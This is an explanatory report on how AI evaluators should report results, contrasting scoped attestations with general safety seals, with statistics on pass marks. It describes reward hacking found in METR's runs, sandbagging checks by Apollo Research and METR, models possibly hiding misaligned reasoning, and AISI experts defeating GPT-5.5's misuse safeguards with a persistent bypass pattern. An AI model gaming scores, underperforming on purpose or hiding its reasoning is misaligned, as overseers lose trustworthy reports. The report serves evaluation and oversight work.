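# Scoped Attestations and Safety Seals in AI Evaluation Reporting

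## What is a scoped attestation, and what is a safety seal?

Developers, governments, non-profit groups and commercial laboratories test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before and after release for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and unintended behaviour. Testers must then decide how to report what they find. A *scoped attestation* is a signed statement that covers only the claim tested, the system, the method, the result and the limits. A *safety seal* is a mark or verdict that presents a product or company as safe or trustworthy in general. The choice between them has become a practical one. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, describes proposals from industry, US states, Congress and the executive branch for having outsiders check AI systems. Some of these proposals would have the outsiders certify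 models.

An invented example shows the difference. A developer sells an assistant called Larkspur, and an outside evaluator wants to know whether it will write phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. The evaluator sends 400 requests and gets six usable emails back. As a scoped attestation, the result might read like this:

> Between 4 and 8 May, the evaluator sent 400 requests for phishing emails to Larkspur 3.1 through its public interface, with the developer's standard filters on. Each request was in English and started a new conversation. Two reviewers read every reply. Six replies (1.5%) contained an email that a fraudster could have used. The evaluator did not test other languages, longer conversations, requests reworded after a refusal, or later versions of Larkspur.

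As a seal, the same result might read:

> Larkspur: Certified Safe AI.

A bank's security officer can tell from the long version that someone who sends 100 requests of the same kind should expect one or two usable emails. The test did not cover fraudsters who write in Spanish or keep arguing after a refusal, so the officer has no evidence either way about them. If the bank runs version 3.2, the officer knows to ask for a new test. The long version does not include a judgement on whether six in 400 is tolerable.

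The seal supplies that judgement and almost nothing else. A reader can infer that somebody compared Larkspur with some requirement and was satisfied, but can't learn the number, the version or that the evaluation concerned phishing. The reader might reasonably suppose that the seal covers children's safety or the privacy of customer data, which the evaluator never looked at. However, a shopkeeper with ten minutes to choose between two assistants can act on the seal, and probably can't do much with the paragraph.

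### The other documents, and who issues them

People in this field use terms loosely. Speakers at an October 2024 workshop asked for shared terminology, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). OpenAI then changed its own usage within about six months. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses "third-party assessments" to mean evaluations. The glossary of its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an *evaluation* as a particular test or measurement and an *assessment* as a broader judgement, which may also draw on documents and interviews, about whether the evidence supports a claim.

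The newer usage is more helpful. Sending Larkspur the 400 requests is an evaluation, and concluding that a bank can safely give Larkspur to its staff would be an assessment. Developers do both kinds of work, as do independent groups such as METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an *audit* as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For "frontier" developers, whose models are at most about a year behind the best, they want an outside auditor with deep access to non-public information. They also want each audit graded by how much confidence it can support.

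*Certification* is a formal decision by a third party, called a certification body, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. The body usually reports the result as a pass or a fail. One such body, UL Solutions, tests AI products against its own criteria, UL 3115, and a product that meets them may carry the UL Mark.

Developers write *model cards* and *system cards* themselves. A model card describes a model, and a system card describes the larger deployed system around it, though Brundage and colleagues note that in practice each often includes material that belongs in the other. Both usually include test results and can also include outsiders' work. OpenAI's system cards, for example, include summaries of outside groups' pre-release evaluations.

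Third-party assessors do different jobs for AI developers, and the job limits what they can honestly state afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions that this work serves among its member firms, which develop frontier AI, in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

In *confirmation*, the outsider examines the developer's own testing, which can mean rerunning the tests, reviewing whether they measure what the developer thinks they measure, or checking the reasoning from results to a safety conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a reviewer who checks whether a set of laboratory questions covers the skills that experts consider necessary for making a biological weapon. In *robustness* work, the outsider tests whether the safety conclusion holds under different methods, including attacks that a malicious user might try. In *supplementation*, the developer brings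 in outside expertise or extra help, for instance to build a test in a specialised field.

In Larkspur's case, a confirming reviewer could report that the developer's figure of 1.5% is sound, but would have no grounds for saying what a determined fraudster could achieve, because nobody tested that. An evaluator doing robustness work might have those grounds. A fraud specialist who helped the developer write the 400 requests has not checked any claim, but a press release that mentions the specialist's involvement could easily lead readers to think otherwise.

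### Certification is itself an attestation

The Frontier Model Forum left matching its three functions to the vocabulary of standards bodies for a later publication. That vocabulary matters here because it undermines the obvious way of framing the dispute. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, set it out in *Conformity assessment* (2020), usually known as ISO/IEC 17000.

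In rough outline, someone gathers evidence about a product by testing or auditing it, and someone reviews that evidence to decide whether it demonstrates that the product fulfils the specified requirements. If it does, the responsible body issues a statement saying so. ISO/IEC call issuing this statement *attestation*. It is called a declaration when the product's provider attests, and certification when an independent third party with no user interest in the product does.

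So a certificate is an attestation, and "attestation versus certification" is the wrong contrast. Sellers also mix the terms. TrustArc, which sells privacy certification, advertises both an official "Letter of Attestation" and a TRUSTe seal on the page for its AI certification. A buyer who prefers "attestations" to "seals" would not be able to choose by label.

Under ISO/IEC 17000, specified requirements "can be detailed or general", so a certificate may rest on one measured property or on something as broad as a principle of fairness. Every attestation also has a scope, meaning the range or characteristics of the things it covers. Even the "Certified Safe AI" badge would have a scope if its issuer followed the standard, but a shopper might not be able to find it. ISO/IEC 17000 leaves the use of marks to other standards.

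In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an attestation also requires a favourable decision. "Six usable emails in 400 requests", with no pass threshold, is only a test result. "Scoped attestation" is therefore broader than the standard's "attestation", since an evaluator can sign one that reports a bad result, or one that nobody has yet judged good or bad.

ISO/IEC treat an outside body's work as first-party if that body acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. On that reading, much of what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation is the developer's own testing with outside participants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) goes further, objecting that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or on vendors that companies select. This objection concerns who signs the result, so it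 applies equally to a seal and to a five-page finding.

### Two choices and four kinds of result

The dispute is about how broad a claim an evaluator should make and, separately, whether the evaluator should give a verdict or a description.

| | Verdict | Description |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow claim** | A pass on one named test | A detailed finding on one question |
| **Broad claim** | A general seal | A long risk report |

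OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, depended on a narrow yes-or-no question. OpenAI said the core safety question was whether a malicious actor could train the model further until it reached "High" capability, a threshold in the company's own risk framework, in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results but did not repeat the expensive training. A reader who looks up "High" can understand such a verdict, but it doesn't show whether the model gives sound medical advice, for example.

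METR's work on *time horizons* is closer to a detailed finding on one question. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from *reward hacking*, in which the model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. A reader who sees both numbers can judge how much the estimate depends on that correction. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed the access OpenAI had granted and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR also cautioned that the measurement depended heavily on METR's own analytical choices.

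General seals are common. IEEE, an engineering association that also writes technical standards, calls its CertifAIEd programme "The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI". Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* is meant to confirm that a product complies with regulations, ethical practices and industry best practices. In November 2026 the ratings firm AIQA Global launched a product seal with a press release titled *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). The UL Mark is harder to classify. It refers to a specific set of criteria, so a diligent buyer can trace what it covers, but UL Solutions also promotes it in the language of a general seal, as a "recognized symbol of trust".

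System cards are the familiar example of broad descriptions. METR has also piloted a Frontier Risk Report, with a questionnaire for developers. Documents like these can cover many risks without reducing them to one word, and the reader has to weigh those risks. A document can also belong to more than one category, such as a long report that ends with a verdict.

A scoped attestation belongs in the narrow row. It can be a pass, as long as the issuer also states the test, the method and the limits. But a narrow attestation isn't necessarily useful. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, and the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An evaluator can also describe a test accurately but have tested the wrong thing.

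### What supporters of each form want

Researchers and evaluators tend to favour detailed statements because they know how much results change with the test set-up. OpenAI cites a British government test of hacking ability in which evaluators raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A score from such a test describes performance at a particular budget, which a one-word verdict would leave out. The British institute, under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024), warned that its evaluations were not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". Its reason was that the science was still immature, which leaves open whether a verdict might become defensible later.

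Supporters of marks are thinking of a different reader, someone who has to sign a contract. IEEE's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage* says certification gives firms credibility with customers, investors and partners, and speeds up sales. IEEE is describing a product it sells, and the claims concern benefits to the company under review more than to the people who use its AI.

Brundage and colleagues make a better case from the buyer's side. Most businesses and government agencies cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves, so a shared, independent conclusion saves each of them from having to try. Without one, buyers cannot tell careful developers who pay for safety work from careless rivals who spend less and make similar claims. Insurers have the same difficulty when they set prices. Brundage and colleagues think publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details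 are rightly confidential and many others need an expert to interpret them.

This argument supports giving outsiders conclusions they can rely on, but it doesn't justify a badge alone. Brundage and colleagues don't ask for one either. They want audit reports to include their scope and reasoning, and findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold.

Regulators need both things, because they must decide whether a company has complied in order to enforce a rule, and they need to know what the tests can and cannot detect in order to write a sensible one. Several of the 2026 proposals described by the Center for Democracy and Technology rely on *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that a law would authorise to check AI developers or their models. These bodies would certify models against specific claims or requirements, so their certificates could be narrow verdicts.

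The general public is the hardest audience to serve. Few people will read a system card, and Nemko names end users among the people its mark should reassure. But in older industries, the public already tends to believe that auditors guarantee more than their mandate covers. Brundage and colleagues list this mismatch as the "expectations gap".

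## What must a statement say for readers to know what was checked?

The developer of a hypothetical Model M might announce that "Model M passed independent cyber safety testing". A reader can't tell whether an outside tester tried to make the model break into a network, tried to bypass its filters with prompts, or gave it a multiple-choice quiz on computer security. A complete attestation has about a dozen fields, each of which usually prevents a particular mistake by the reader.

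Lists of what evaluators should report are fairly new. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is the most useful list for *agentic* systems, which use tools and work through a task over many steps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower but more detailed. It has 28 criteria for reporting *benchmarks*, meaning fixed sets of questions or tasks, that measure chemical and biological abilities. A developer's report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting the minimum. The report itself must contain all the required information, so that readers don't have to look for it in other papers.

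STREAM grades only how an evaluation is reported. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report of a badly flawed evaluation can comply, as long as an outside reviewer could find the flaws from it. OpenAI's list of six recommended items for future standards leaves out statistical uncertainty, the evaluator's ties to the developer and an expiry date.

### The claim and the pass mark

OpenAI sorts most claims into three kinds. Each kind needs a different *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control logic around the model during the test.

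| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** the system can do a type of task when the evaluator draws out its best | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have | Harness, tools, elicitation guidance, budget, cost, time, and why the set-up is a fair proxy for the ability |
| **Comparison:** system A outperforms system B | One shared harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared tasks, tools, scoring, harness and budget, the cost, and known limitations |
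| **Safeguards:** the protections hold against a given attack | A set-up built to produce the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary | The behaviour at issue, the safeguards tested, the attack strategy, the harness and the effort allowed |

Model M's announcement could fit any of the three rows. This matters because a model that refuses nearly every hacking request may still be very good at hacking once someone gets past the refusals, and a model that loses to a rival in a shared harness might win in a harness built for it.

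A fourth kind of claim is about *propensity*, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. For example, a reader may ask whether Model M would deceive its users or hack something unprompted. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for propensity, or for misalignment more generally. One difficulty is that a harness that supports longer tasks may also change which unintended behaviours appear. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies, also excludes propensity from its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), along with safeguard tests and agentic tests. So these lists give little help to an evaluator who wants to attest that a model is honest.

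A claim of any of these kinds has to be specific. The International Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to acknowledge what the definition excludes. McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to specify the type of attacker and the route to harm. Their hypothetical example is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. If an evaluator omits these details, a reader might apply a result about amateurs to a government's weapons programme.

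The evaluator should also disclose what score would have counted as bad. In another example from STREAM, a developer tests for expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting with multiple-choice questions on which human novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the skill, since answering these questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A model that scores above 60% may or may not have it. Readers who see only the score wouldn't know that the test is better at ruling out the skill than at confirming it.

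McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting pass thresholds before the test and filing them with a credible outsider. Otherwise an evaluator can decide what counts as a pass after seeing the score.

### The tasks and the scoring

A test's answer format can change how models compare. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI ran a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 and older o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier single-answer format may have reached its ceiling.

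A reader of the first result would conclude that o3 was no better at virology, even though OpenAI had named the format. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. Reports need to name the format, but most readers also need a sentence on how it affects the score.

STREAM's other criteria for this field include the number of tasks, who wrote the answer key, and a sample question, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary. A sample question is probably the quickest way to show a non-expert how hard a test is and whether it resembles the danger in question.

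Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and these graders can favour models from their own family. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. If no one reports such a check, readers may mistake the grader's errors for the tested model's.

### The system: version, safeguards, harness and tools

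A product name can cover several models. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR clarified in an online discussion that METR had tested the gpt-5-thinking variant, and agreed that it would have been good to specify this. If a report doesn't name the variant, readers may apply its findings to a model that nobody tested.

Versions can also change during a test. For METR's evaluation of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI supplied one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. METR learned on 11 November that the second was final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR published this timeline and based its main results on runs made after the warning. McCaslin and colleagues also want the report to state whether the tested version is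 identical to the released one and, if it isn't, to estimate the difference in ability.

The safeguards field keeps readers from mistaking refusal for inability. If M scores 5% on a hacking test with its filters on, it may lack the skill or it may be refusing. OpenAI says that for GPT-5 it let groups testing cybersecurity and biosafety try models both with and without safety mitigations. The unprotected version does not always show the worst case. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological evaluations in which the protected version of o1 scored higher, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages performance. Evaluators should therefore report results for both versions where possible.

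Whether a model shows an ability at all can depend on the harness. According to OpenAI, a model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, yet never finish it in a simpler one. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness used *compaction*, which preserves relevant context during long runs. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness.

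However, a developer's harness isn't always the strongest. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon for 50% reliability at about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's own harness, but at less than an hour in Codex, the developer's harness. METR couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks, and it suspected that Codex suits a different style of work. Even so, the gap is a good reason for evaluators to name the harness they used, and to report both results if they tried two.

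Evaluators should separately list the tools a model could use during testing. Otherwise, readers may credit the model with knowledge that it looked up on the web, or, if it was tested without web access, underestimate what it would do for ordinary users who have web access.

### The budget and the effort

OpenAI includes turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost in the budget. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, as in the British hacking test that OpenAI cites, the score is only a lower bound, and readers who don't know this will mistake it for the most the model can do.

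OpenAI also suggests that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of each success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attack attempt costs $20 and works one time in 50, a success costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals can afford that, though a "2% success rate" sounds reassuring.

*Elicitation* is the work an evaluator does to draw out a system's best performance or worst behaviour. Too little elicitation makes the model look weaker than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also warns against tuning the set-up so closely to the test that the score no longer reflects the model's general ability. It recommends that evaluators record each change they make to prompts or scoring between runs, along with the reason for it and its effect.

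Evaluators testing safeguards should match the effort of the attacker they have in mind. OpenAI describes how experts at Britain's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking. They used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted one bypass pattern into the conversation and preserved it from turn to turn. The pattern worked across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. If the experts had only tried simple prompts and failed, they could have truthfully reported that they didn't break the safeguards, and many readers would have concluded that experts can't. OpenAI adds that an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. An attestation should therefore include a rough measure of effort, such as expert hours.

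### Checks on whether the score is valid

OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a result, and wants evaluators to report how they looked for each.

The first two, reward hacking and contamination, usually inflate a score. In reward hacking, a model might find the hidden tests that will grade its work. METR looked for reward hacking in 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An AI monitor flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed reward hacks in 14, which METR rescored as failures. METR also disclosed that the monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models, which gives readers some idea of how many it might have missed. Contamination means that the model saw the answers during training or can find them online during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

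The other three mostly make a score too low. *Refusals* hide ability, so the evaluator should report how many answers they affected. *Broken problems* have missing files, wrong answer keys or other faults that make success impossible, although some faults expose a shortcut instead. METR found seven problematic tasks when it reviewed failed runs, and published its estimate with and without them. It acknowledged that looking for faults only in failed runs is biased, since it can only raise the estimate.

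*Sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance by a model that recognises the test, is the hardest of the five to rule out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning often showed signs that it suspected a test. METR found no evidence of sandbagging by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but acknowledged that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging had occurred.

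The hazards that matter most depend on whether a high or low score would be reassuring. On a test of dangerous ability, the main worry is refusals, broken problems and sandbagging, because they make a capable model look harmless. On a test of whether a model gives sound medical advice, contamination and reward hacking would mislead a patient more.

### The result and its uncertainty

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with different but similar questions. If another model scores 87, the two intervals overlap heavily and the four-point gap may be due to chance, but a reader who sees only the two scores will probably buy the second model.

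The same calculation improves the Larkspur attestation. Six usable phishing emails from 400 requests is 1.5%, with an interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%, so the bank's security officer should allow for as many as three usable emails per 100 requests. This assumes that the 400 requests resemble the ones fraudsters would send, because a confidence interval does not correct for an unrepresentative set of requests. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance.

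An average can also hide a single dangerous answer. McCaslin and colleagues expect that the mean and the maximum will usually be the most informative figures, since one set of working instructions for a weapon could be enough to cause a disaster. They want a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why there isn't one. If the humans are "experts", the report should describe their field, how many took part, how long they had and what they could look up. Poorly motivated experts score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

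### What the evaluator could see, and who paid

Outside evaluators can't observe some facts that affect a result. For instance, they can read a model's reasoning but can't tell from the text alone whether the developer trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of it. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR therefore asked OpenAI about such facts in a new "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

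METR used a checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of what OpenAI had asserted. OpenAI's statements included the following:

- It had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.
- It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
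- It was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work.

METR added that it had not verified these statements and was assuming they were true. That admission belongs in the attestation, because readers would otherwise think METR had checked the statements. The checklist replaces vague trust in a developer with specific statements that a whistleblower or a later investigation could contradict, though it doesn't make the answers true. STREAM, by contrast, lets a developer that can't safely publish a detail show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then vouches for it in the report.

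The access field should list what the evaluator received. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR listed the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up Codex, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Without such a list, readers might assume a much deeper inspection when the evaluator had only the public product.

A statement must also say whether the developer paid the assessor and whether it had control over publication. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. Contract excerpts it has published require assessors to submit their work for its written approval before publication. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts access and tokens from companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each evaluation either "Partnership" or "No company involvement".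 Only three of the 15 entries have the second label, all for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, as someone who knew only that METR was "independent" might well have done.

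### The date, and what would make the statement lapse

The date of the test matters more than the date of publication, since the model may have changed in between. McCaslin and colleagues would also include how long the developer's safety team had to consider the results before release, because a team can investigate a strange score in two weeks but usually not in an afternoon.

An attestation can go out of date even if nobody alters the model, because users find better prompts, build better harnesses and discover new ways past its safeguards. STREAM asks for a forecast of such improvements over the next three to six months, or one to two years for models that anyone can download. If an attestation has no expiry date, a developer can keep quoting a reassuring result long after it has stopped being informative.

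When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and concluded that the risk of AI takeover from models on that trend was very low. The conclusion would not cover an exceptional breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in computing power. Because METR stated both the period and these exceptions, readers could have recognised when to stop relying on the conclusion. Most attestations could include a simpler limit, such as "until the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards, and for no more than six months".

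### Admitting what the tests could not establish

A complete attestation also reports where the test fell short of its aim. METR (2026) did this in its June summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. It also sometimes misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue.

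METR then said that it had not managed to find an upper limit, and that finding one by testing alone would require more hard tasks. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on trends across earlier models and on a little information from Anthropic. METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, evaluations and information.

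If METR had left the admission out, readers would have taken "38 of our hardest tasks" as proof that somebody had found the model's limits. But the summary omits the number of successes, the token budget and a description of the harness, so an outsider can't judge how close Mythos 5 came to solving every task. Disclosing the main limitation is valuable, but readers need the other fields too.

### Rewriting the claim about Model M

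A complete statement need not be long. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. With invented numbers, "Model M passed independent cyber safety testing" could become:

> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, Evaluator E tested whether Model M, build 4.2, could break into simulated small-business networks unaided. M attempted 120 unpublished tasks once each, with its safeguards off. E ran the tasks in its own harness, which gave M a command line, no internet access and 5 million tokens per attempt. E spent 60 hours improving the set-up on practice tasks. M succeeded 18 times (15%; 95% interval 10–22%), below the 25% pass mark that E had fixed beforehand. The number of successes was still rising at the token limit. E read every transcript, rescored two runs as failures because M had cheated, and found no refusals,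 memorised answers, broken tasks or signs of deliberate underperformance. E saw M's reasoning but no training records. The developer stated that customers receive build 4.2, but E did not verify this. The developer paid E a fixed fee and checked this text for confidential information. This statement expires on 13 September 2026, or when the developer changes M or its tools.

M still passes, but a careful reader now knows that the pass might not survive a larger budget. The attestation also leaves these questions open:

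- **Would M's safeguards stop an attacker?** E switched them off, so the test provides no evidence about them.
- **How much would M help a human hacker?** M worked alone. A skilled person working with M might get much further.
- **What would repeated attempts achieve?** If luck alone decided which 18 tasks M solved, ten tries at any one network would succeed about 80% of the time. If the other 102 tasks are simply beyond M, ten tries would gain nothing. One attempt per task can't distinguish these cases.
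- **Would M attack a real company successfully?** Real networks are messier than simulated ones, and may have staff watching for intruders.
- **Would M hack something when nobody had asked it to?** That is a question about propensity, and E tested capability.
- **Is M more dangerous than its rivals?** E tested no other model.
- **Is 25% the right pass mark?** E chose the mark before the test, which protects against moving it afterwards. But nothing in the attestation explains why breaking into one network in five would be acceptable and one in three would not.

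## How much information does a pass mark lose?

Model M passed with 18 successes in 120 attempts. It would also have passed with 0 or 29, and a reader who sees only "passed" can't tell these results apart. The reader also doesn't learn how many attempts were made, which matters most when a result looks perfect.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an evaluator sends a model *n* dangerous requests and the model refuses every one. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and each request is an independent trial, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

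(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. An evaluator who wants 99% confidence would divide 4.6 by the number of trials instead of three.

| Trials, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Harmful replies this allows in ten million requests |
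|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1,000,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 100,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 10,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 1,000 |

All four results would earn the same pass. The true failure rate could be far below the upper bound in every row, but a company that expects ten million such requests would want to know whether the evidence is consistent with up to 100,000 harmful replies or only up to 1,000.

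Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes many trials. An evaluator would need three million trials without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure per million requests. The same arithmetic limits claims about what a model can do reliably, since even a flawless score on 100 tasks is consistent with a failure rate of 3%. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% reliability, using a suite of over a hundred tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an accurate figure for 99% reliability would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short.

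Near-perfect scores also make it hard to say how capable a model is. On a hacking suite built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, which take a human up to about 12 hours. The suite had no harder tasks, so AISI reports very wide upper error bars for both models.

### When the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the requests the model will receive later. Evaluators often break the first assumption by repeating tasks. METR, for example, runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Later runs of a task therefore mostly repeat the first result. If the agent succeeds half the time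 on the tasks with mixed results, six runs of one task provide only about as much evidence about the overall success rate as 1.4 runs of separate tasks.

Suppose an evaluator gets 300 clean trials by sending 50 dangerous requests six times each, and refusals are as lopsided as GPT-5's successes. The 300 trials would be worth roughly 70 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 4%. If the model always responded the same way to a repeated request, the evaluator would have only 50 independent trials and an upper bound of 6%.

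Attackers break the second assumption because they don't pick requests at random. They look for a bypass pattern like the one AISI's experts found for GPT-5.5. A model may refuse thousands of ordinary dangerous requests in a row before anyone discovers such a pattern, then comply almost every time someone copies it, so the rule of three doesn't limit the risk from these attacks.

Retakes are another problem. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent requests without a failure. If its developer submits 20 slightly different versions, none of them any safer, the chance that at least one completes the test without a failure is about 63%. A detailed statement about a version that passed would be just as misleading as a seal if it left out the other 19.

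### How the meaning of a pass depends on who applies

Evaluations fail some safe products and pass some unsafe ones. Suppose 1,000 products apply, and the test passes 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the unsafe ones.

| | If 10% of applicants are unsafe | If 40% of applicants are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products that pass | 20 of 100 | 80 of 400 |
| Safe products that pass | 855 of 900 | 570 of 600 |
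| All products that pass | 875 | 650 |
| Chance that a product with the mark is unsafe | 20/875, about 2.3% | 80/650, about 12% |

The test and the pass mark are identical in both columns, but a certified product is more than five times as likely to be unsafe in the second. A certified product in the second column is also more likely to be unsafe than an untested product in the first, where 10% of untested products are unsafe.

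A pass on this test always divides the odds that a product is unsafe by 4.75, which is 95 divided by 20. The odds after the test therefore depend on the odds before it, and offering a mark can make those worse. A company with a poor reputation may have more to gain from a mark than one that buyers already trust, so the mark may attract applicants whose products are more likely to be unsafe. Economists call this *adverse selection*, and TRUSTe's privacy seal for websites is a well-known case.

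Publishing a detailed statement doesn't remove this problem, because the starting odds affect what readers should conclude from any test. But scores can help buyers distinguish between products that passed. Suppose that 100 of the 875 passing products in the first group passed narrowly, and that 15 of these are unsafe. The risk is then 15% for a narrow pass and about 0.6% (5 of 775) for the other passing products. A buyer who sees only the mark has to assume a risk of 2.3% for both.

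The 95% and the 20% are invented, and evaluators of frontier AI would struggle to replace them with real figures. To measure how often unsafe models pass, they would need models already known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Models made unsafe on purpose could provide some evidence, but they might differ from a model that became dangerous by accident.

### How test conditions move the result

The same model can also pass or fail depending on how the evaluator runs and scores the test. For example, in the AISI hacking test that OpenAI cites in its playbook, using ten times as many tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Model M scored 15% with 5 million tokens per attempt, against a pass mark of 25%. A 59% improvement would raise M's score to about 24%, which is still a pass, but it would raise a score of 16% to about 25.4%, which is a fail.

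AISI found a similar pattern on its suite of narrower hacking tasks. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. AISI reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, but cautions that it ran too few trials to estimate the rates precisely.

The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. The Decoder reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking time horizons was 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens, but 40 to 50 days at 50 million. A certifier that relied on the 2.5-million-token estimate might make its certificates valid for too long.

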